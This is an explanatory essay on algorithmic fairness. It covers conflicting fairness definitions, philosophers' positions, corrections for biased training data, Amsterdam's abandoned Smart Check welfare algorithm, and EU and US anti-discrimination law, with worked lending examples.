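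Replacing calibration with base rate tracking doesn't avoid the conflict between definitions either. Stewart and colleagues prove that when groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, scores that satisfy base rate tracking can't also have equal averages across groups among people with the same outcome. The same holds if the criterion uses the ratio of the average score to the base rate instead of the difference between them.

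### The case for comparing errors

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal accuracy in scores bears on what people should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do. She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A court that fears releasing a dangerous person more than jailing a harmless one will accept more false positives to avoid false negatives. In her view, fairness requires the court to weigh the two errors the same way for everyone. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45/28) and 0.5 for White defendants (23/48), which is the pattern one would expect if false positives were considered less serious for Black defendants.

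However, the ratios can differ even if the decision maker weighs mistakes identically in both groups. In the lending example, a single threshold gives ratios of 1.5 in group A (30/20) and 1 in group B (20/20) because the recorded base rates differ. In Hedden's coin example, the ratios are 3 and 1 even though the threshold and base rates are the same for both groups. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, because the data may be biased, for instance, or the program may compound an earlier injustice. She prefers to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting a program use race to decide which other facts are relevant. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better among White defendants than among Black defendants.

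According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King think a decision maker must care equally about each group, and they treat differences in this ratio between groups as initial evidence that she does not. If fairness depends on her attitude, equal ratios can't prove that she is fair, since a lender who doesn't care equally about each group might achieve them by luck.

In a 2023 paper, David Gray Grant argues for the stronger claim that fairness requires equalized odds. He is concerned about what he calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to show that they would. The lender described earlier, with detailed files on group A and almost empty files on group B, illustrates the problem. Its scores were calibrated, but it approved 450 of the 600 good borrowers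 in group A and none of the 600 in group B.

Checking for equalized odds reveals the problem here but doesn't solve it. Everyone in group B has the same score, so the lender can choose among them only by lottery, which approves repayers and defaulters equally often. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender would have to approve repayers and defaulters equally often in group A too. Lazar and Stone's criterion suits this case better. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. For example, the lender could collect rent records from group B without worsening predictions for group A.

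Lazar and Stone also argue that unequal accuracy matters more when past injustice has made a group harder to predict, because people who accept lower accuracy for that group reinforce the injustice. Injustice did not make the coins in room B less predictable, so Hedden's example does not count against this view.

Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Suppose a court uses calibrated scores and one threshold for everyone. A harmless Black defendant with a high score can complain that the court made a mistake about her, but it would have made the same mistake about a White defendant with that score. Long therefore denies that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants shows that she faced a greater risk of being misjudged because of her race. He thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm a mistake does to members of each group, so the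 court should set a different threshold for a poorer group if unnecessarily high bail does its members more harm.

Long's argument is effective against the view that the gap in error rates is itself the wrong. It is less effective against Grant, who objects that the scores contain so little information about some people. Hu adds that the same reasoning undermines Long's preference for calibration. Badly calibrated scores for Black defendants would not show that a particular defendant got a wrong score because she was Black, since she also belongs to many other groups.

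### Separating predictions from decisions

Some of these philosophers assess scores, while others assess what people do with them. Fabian Beigang proposes treating fair prediction and fair allocation as separate problems. Hedden draws a similar distinction and compares it to traffic policy. A fee for driving in the city at rush hour reduces congestion but is harder on poor commuters. He would rather keep the fee and cut taxes for low earners than complicate the fee with exemptions. Similarly, a court could leave a fair score unchanged and correct an unjust result elsewhere, perhaps by using different thresholds.

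Scores can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when this can happen with one threshold for every group. Suppose the lender's records are accurate, and 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the high score, and how many repay | 600, of whom 480 repay | 550, of whom 400 repay |
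| High score | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| People with the low score, and how many repay | 400, of whom 120 repay | 450, of whom 100 repay |
| Low score | 0.30 | 0.22 |

All the scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80 per cent of repayers and 30 per cent of defaulters in both groups. But 80 per cent of approved applicants repay in group A and 73 per cent in group B. Chouldechova's theorem shows that such a gap is unavoidable when error rates are equal but base rates differ. Treating scores and decisions separately therefore removes the conflict between calibrated scores and equal error rates, where suitable scores exist. Someone who wants the decisions to satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity still has to choose between them.

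Another way to reduce the conflict, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Beigang, is to compare only matched pairs of people who are alike in every respect except, say, race. Matching removes differences in base rates that come from other features, so both definitions can hold among the matched people. But it leaves out people without a match, and it assumes that race can be separated from features such as income, which some philosophers deny.

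### Whether the metrics miss the point

Some critics think the debate gives statistics too much importance. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that most prominent definitions equalise some form of accuracy, which is not enough to ensure equal justice. *Fairness*, a chapter on algorithmic bias, accepts that calibration captures a kind of fairness but holds that this kind has no value unless background institutions are just. In unjust conditions, the chapter would give priority to other values of justice, and it suggests replacing thresholds with weighted lotteries in some cases.

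Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime she has not committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. A hiring tool can likewise pass a bias audit without measuring anything relevant to the job. One tool that assessed video interviews scored the same video much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid work such as retail and call centres, so the burden falls mostly on applicants for those jobs. A comparison of groups within a single tool would not reveal this.

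The effects of scores can also depend on who uses them. In Kentucky, the introduction of risk scores benefited White defendants more than Black defendants, largely because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of the whole system of organisation, rules, officials and software, so it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair. He would leave it to democratic politics to decide how large a disparity is acceptable. For example, Amazon said it chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, but the service covered White residents more than twice as often as Black residents. He thinks scholars can't settle how far a company must make up for centuries of injustice.

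This is a good argument against certifying a system as fair because its rates are equal, but a weaker one against measuring those rates. Narayanan himself considers error rates meaningful as diagnostics, and credits the algorithmic fairness movement with holding companies and governments to account.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher develops the idea that the definitions are diagnostics. He proposes that passing or failing a criterion can be evidence about whether a system is fair, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the system's task and on what people already know about it. He thinks every criterion has counterexamples, both as a necessary condition for fairness and as a sufficient one. An auditor treats a criterion as necessary by calling a system unfair because it fails, while an engineer treats it as sufficient by training a program to satisfy it and then considering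 the program fair. On this view, the impossibility theorems are less troubling, because pieces of evidence can support different conclusions without contradicting one another.

Evidence is strong only if it would be much less likely in the opposite case. As Fleisher notes, ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without any special effort, so passing that test may reveal little. Suppose an auditor thinks a system is as likely to be fair as unfair, and expects 90 per cent of fair systems and 80 per cent of unfair ones to be calibrated. These numbers are invented. If the system passes, the probability that it is fair rises only from 50 to 53 per cent:

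0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

If it fails, the probability that it is unfair rises to 67 per cent, or 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10).

The evidence view, which treats a failed statistical test as evidence of unfairness, fits most of the examples better than the alternatives. Unequal error rates between rooms of randomly assigned people aren't evidence of unfairness, but unequal error rates between races are worth investigating in a city with a record of biased policing. However, an auditor can't estimate how often unfair systems fail a test unless she already has some account of what makes a system unfair. Someone who objects to compounding injustice and someone who objects only to deliberate exclusion could reasonably disagree about how much the same gap in error rates proves.

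### What people judge fair

Researchers have also asked people which outcomes they consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed people about a hypothetical hospital program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each question gave the accuracy of two models, each trained on one race alone, and the relative amount of training data, although some questions left out one or both facts. Participants then rated three versions of a joint model from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). If the separate models were right 88 and 78 per cent of the time, for example, the choices were:

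- 88 per cent accuracy for both races
- 83 per cent for both races
- 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the joint model. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the gap, significantly above the one that gave both races the average accuracy. Its advantage over the one that raised both races to the higher accuracy was less certain, but surprising, because raising both makes Race B better off and nobody worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracies as a reference point.

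The explanation for a gap also seemed to matter. When the race with more training data had the less accurate model, participants rated keeping the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, a shortage of data could explain the other race's lower accuracy. Keeping the gap still had the highest average rating in that condition, but not significantly. Participants may have thought builders should correct a gap caused by missing data. But a significant result in only one condition doesn't prove that the two conditions differ.

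Tong and colleagues conclude that people may consider equal rates unfair when groups really differ. The study is too narrow to establish this for the public. The survey ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and only 85 of the 380 people who started it met the conditions for inclusion. Most of those 85 were young and technically trained. The questions varied how accurate a model was for each race, not how common cancer was, so they tested the effect of real group differences (infra-marginality) only indirectly. People might judge differently if the questions were about jail or about real, named races.

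A large, representative survey could show which policies people would accept as legitimate and which facts they want to know before they judge, but it could not show which definition of fairness is correct, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority. Surveys can also help with narrower questions, such as how bad each kind of mistake is. In a study that Narayanan describes, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose that much risk.

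## What happens when a biased system is corrected

Attempts to repair unfair systems test whether removing a statistical bias removes the unfairness, and whether making a system satisfy a fairness definition removes its bias.

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes three points at which engineers can intervene. Before training, they can change the data, for example by giving some past borrowers more weight than others. During training, they can add a fairness requirement, so that the program looks for the most accurate rule that satisfies it. After training, they can adjust the scores or set a different threshold for each group. Later steps may undo an early correction. Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a company that has hired 49 per cent of its female applicants and 51 per cent of its male ones, and knows nothing else about them. A program trained on these records gives every woman a score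 of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company would hire all the men and none of the women.

### Recovering the best rule from faulty records

A fairness requirement can make a program more accurate, as Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove. They ask whether a program trained on faulty records can still find the best rule, meaning the one that makes the fewest mistakes about people's true outcomes. The records may list some of group B's repayers as defaulters. They may also leave out some of its members, with repayers and defaulters missing at different rates. The proof relies on these assumptions:

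- The best rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, so the groups truly repay at the same rate.
- Everyone the best rule approves is equally likely to repay, and everyone it refuses is equally likely to default.
- The records for group A are accurate, and the faults in group B's records affect people with the same outcome at random.
- The program can tell which group an applicant belongs to, and it has unlimited data.

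Under these assumptions, requiring equal true positive rates on the faulty records leads the program to the best rule, as long as group A is large enough and outcomes are predictable enough.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. In each group, the best rule approves 600, of whom 480 repay, and refuses 400, of whom 80 would have repaid. The lender's records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Of the 600 people the best rule approves in group B, only 240 are recorded as repayers, so a program that minimises recorded errors will refuse all 600.

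| Rule | Recorded errors in A | Recorded errors in B | Total | Equal true positive rates on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 200 | 400 | 600 | Yes (86% and 86%) |
| Best rule for A, refuse everyone in B | 200 | 280 | 480 | No (86% and 0%) |
| Refuse everyone | 560 | 280 | 840 | Yes (0% and 0%) |

The best rule still has equal true positive rates because the false labels affect the same share of group B's repayers whether the rule approves them or not. Requiring equal true positive rates rules out refusing only group B, and the best rule makes the fewest recorded errors among the rules that meet this requirement. It makes 200 real mistakes about group B, compared with 560 if the lender refused the whole group.

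Let r be group B's share of applicants, η the best rule's error rate and ν the share of group B's repayers with false labels. If false labels are the only fault, the method works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.2. If group B made up more than three quarters of applicants, the result would be negative and the program would refuse everyone in both groups. When group B is at most a quarter of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works for any share of false labels below 100 per cent.

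Other corrections are less reliable. Equalized odds would rule out the best rule here, because its recorded false positive rate is 27 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. Demographic parity can fail when people are missing from the records. If the best rule approves half of each group and never errs, but the records omit half of group B's repayers, the rule approves only a third of the people in group B's records. False labels don't change how many people the best rule approves, so it would still satisfy demographic parity, although Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate in that case too.

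Engineers can also reweight the data, counting group B's recorded repayers more heavily until the recorded repayment rates match. This works for either fault alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B repay, but the records omit two thirds of the defaulters and list half of the repayers as defaulters. The records then show 100 repayers among 400 people, which is the correct rate of 25 per cent, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of the repayers still have false labels, so a program that refused the whole group would make no more recorded errors than one that approved exactly the people who repay.

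*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's approach to other fairness requirements and kinds of data, provided the most accurate rule is itself fair. A fairness requirement helps the program find that rule only because the rule already meets the requirement.

### Satisfying a definition on faulty records

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines whether a lender that satisfies a fairness definition on faulty records also satisfies it in reality. In the paper's model, people with higher scores are more likely to repay, and the lender sets a threshold for each group to maximise its profit while satisfying the definition. The table shows whether each definition still holds for people's true outcomes.

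| Fault in the data | Equal approval rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some repayers in the disadvantaged group have false labels | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some defaulters in the advantaged group have false labels | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| Scores are too low for repayers in the disadvantaged group | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Scores are too low for everyone in the disadvantaged group | Fails | Fails | Fails |

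Equalized odds requires both of the last two columns to hold, so it is vulnerable to every fault in the table.

Enforcing a definition of fairness on faulty records can create unfairness. Suppose a lender already treats two groups alike. In each group, it approves 480 of the 600 people who would repay and 120 of the 400 who would default. A clerk then wrongly lists a random 100 of group B's repayers as defaulters, including 80 whom the lender approved. On these records, the false positive rate, which is the share of listed defaulters who were approved, is 30 per cent in group A and 200/500, or 40 per cent, in group B. If the lender equalises the rates by refusing a random quarter of the people it would have approved in group B, 120 good borrowers lose their loans. Group B's true positive rate, the share of actual repayers who are approved, falls from 80 to 60 per cent, while group A's stays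 at 80.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested their results on credit scores of Black and white Americans. They treated the data as accurate, then lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would have refused every Black applicant even when the errors were fairly small. All the fairness requirements they tested prevented this. Approval rates and true positive rates that the lender equalised using the altered data were also equal in the original data, but when it tried to equalise false positive rates, the true gap in those rates grew from less than one percentage point to about four.

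The requirements also raised the thresholds for both groups, so errors in Black borrowers' records led the lender to refuse some white borrowers. Blum and Stangl's result avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone the best rule approves is equally likely to repay. When the chance of repaying changes gradually with the score, false labels make borrowers near the threshold look like bad risks. The lender then raises its thresholds, and the true positive rates stay equal but fall in both groups.

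### When fairness costs accuracy

A program that must meet an extra requirement can't make fewer errors on its training records than one without that requirement, which is why people often say that fairness reduces accuracy. But if the records are wrong, the loss may not be real. In the original lending example, 600 people in group B would repay, but the records list 100 of them as defaulters. A lender that approved exactly those 600 people would appear 90 per cent accurate for group B. One that approved only the 500 recorded repayers would appear perfect, although its true accuracy would be 90 per cent. If the second lender equalised approval rates by approving the other 100, its recorded accuracy would fall while its true accuracy rose.

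Liao and Naghizadeh found the same effect in two other datasets, on income and German credit. After they falsified some of the training labels, programs with a fairness requirement were sometimes more accurate on unaltered data than programs without one.

There is a real conflict between accuracy and a fairness requirement when the most accurate rule for predicting true outcomes violates the requirement. For example, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the groups truly repay at different rates. In that situation, requiring equal true positive rates can also make an imperfect predictor less accurate. To find out whether the conflict is real or comes from inaccurate records, a lender would need accurate outcomes for at least a sample of applicants, including some it would normally refuse. Correcting the records would still not answer Hellman's objection to refusing someone whose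 low salary results from discrimination.

### Offsetting one bias with another

If accurate predictions would continue an injustice, developers can deliberately make them inaccurate. Danks and London defend this option, giving the example of a healthcare program trained on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the existing one. Suppose group B's true repayment rate is 0.50 but would have been 0.60 without discrimination. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate for the group would create a statistical bias of +0.10 to offset a moral one. If the true rate were 0.60 and the records wrongly showed 0.50, the same adjustment would remove a statistical bias.

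Biases can cancel out in the total while still affecting individuals. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a program that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another, so the program's overall results look fair. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second program to predict people's groups from how much each feature contributed to their scores. If its predictions are better than chance, the first program treats the groups differently.

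Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, raises a related problem in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says there are countless ways to make a program select equal numbers of men and women, and many of them may not serve the reason for wanting equal numbers. Deliberate bias may still be justified in some cases, but these objections show that equal totals are not enough and that developers need to check whether the adjustment helps the people the original bias harmed.

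### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a biased program, Smart Check, and then used it on real welfare applicants. The city began designing it in 2019 to choose which applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been choosing, and more than half of the investigations that followed found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

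The newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project together. Their joint account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

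For its fairness definition, the city chose to equalise the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure differs from the false positive rate, whose denominator includes only people whose applications needed no investigation. The first version's results show that the choice of measure mattered.

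| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the program wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the difference was 70 per cent. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The program was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

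The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. When the city tested the new version on earlier applications, the two groups' false positive shares were almost equal. However, the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the false positive rate for full-time parents rose further above that for other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the impossibility theorems concern only exact equality.

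Representatives of welfare clients had opposed the project from the beginning. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about it in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the program disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Henk Kroon, an advocate at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worried that officials would hide behind the technology. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the results by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off.

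In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted program, and the direction of the bias reversed.

| Group with more wrongful flags | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted, earlier applications | Reweighted, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

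The program also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. It finds the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since Ferrara warns that fairness figures for small groups are unreliable. For example, if the program had wrongly flagged 22 per cent of 800 women and 18 per cent of 800 men, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20.

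In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The team had wanted another year to improve the algorithm. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was also discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. The trial shows that a correction can work on past applicants and fail on new ones. It doesn't show that a fair version was impossible, because the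 city corrected only for nationality and stopped before trying a higher threshold.

### What the law allows

Some corrections may be illegal even if they work. European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, and Meding notes that it doesn't require intent. The ban on it protects equal treatment of individuals, and a lender that set different thresholds for different ethnic groups could break it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The ban on this protects equal opportunity between groups but balances it against other aims, so a lender can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

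Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It also gives preventing discrimination limited priority over privacy. Providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them after correcting the bias.

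The EU amended the Act in June 2026, before most of these duties took effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. In its proposal for the amendments, the European Commission also sought to extend the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time.

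Passing a statistical test does not prove that a system is lawful. Weerts points out that such tests can measure a difference between men and women but can't determine whether it is justified or which population is the right comparison. Meding adds that a company could pick whichever measure makes its system look fair, a practice known as "fairness hacking".

American law makes a similar distinction. It bans disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The ban reflects the value of judging people without regard to those characteristics. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Such bans are an obstacle to corrections that rely on group membership, including Blum and Stangl's, which can give each group its own rule.

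The disparate impact rule covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without sufficient justification. It is based on the value that people should not face needless barriers, intended or not. Federal support for the rule has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give its enforcement low priority. The reasons given in the order are that the rule pushes employers to take race into account, and that merit and the equal treatment of individuals matter. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

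However, an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits against employers, and states can enforce their own laws. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to stop recognising disparate impact under federal equal credit law.

The lender with faulty records can avoid most of these legal problems by tracing the informal loans missing from its files, counting them for applicants in both groups, and applying the same threshold to everyone.
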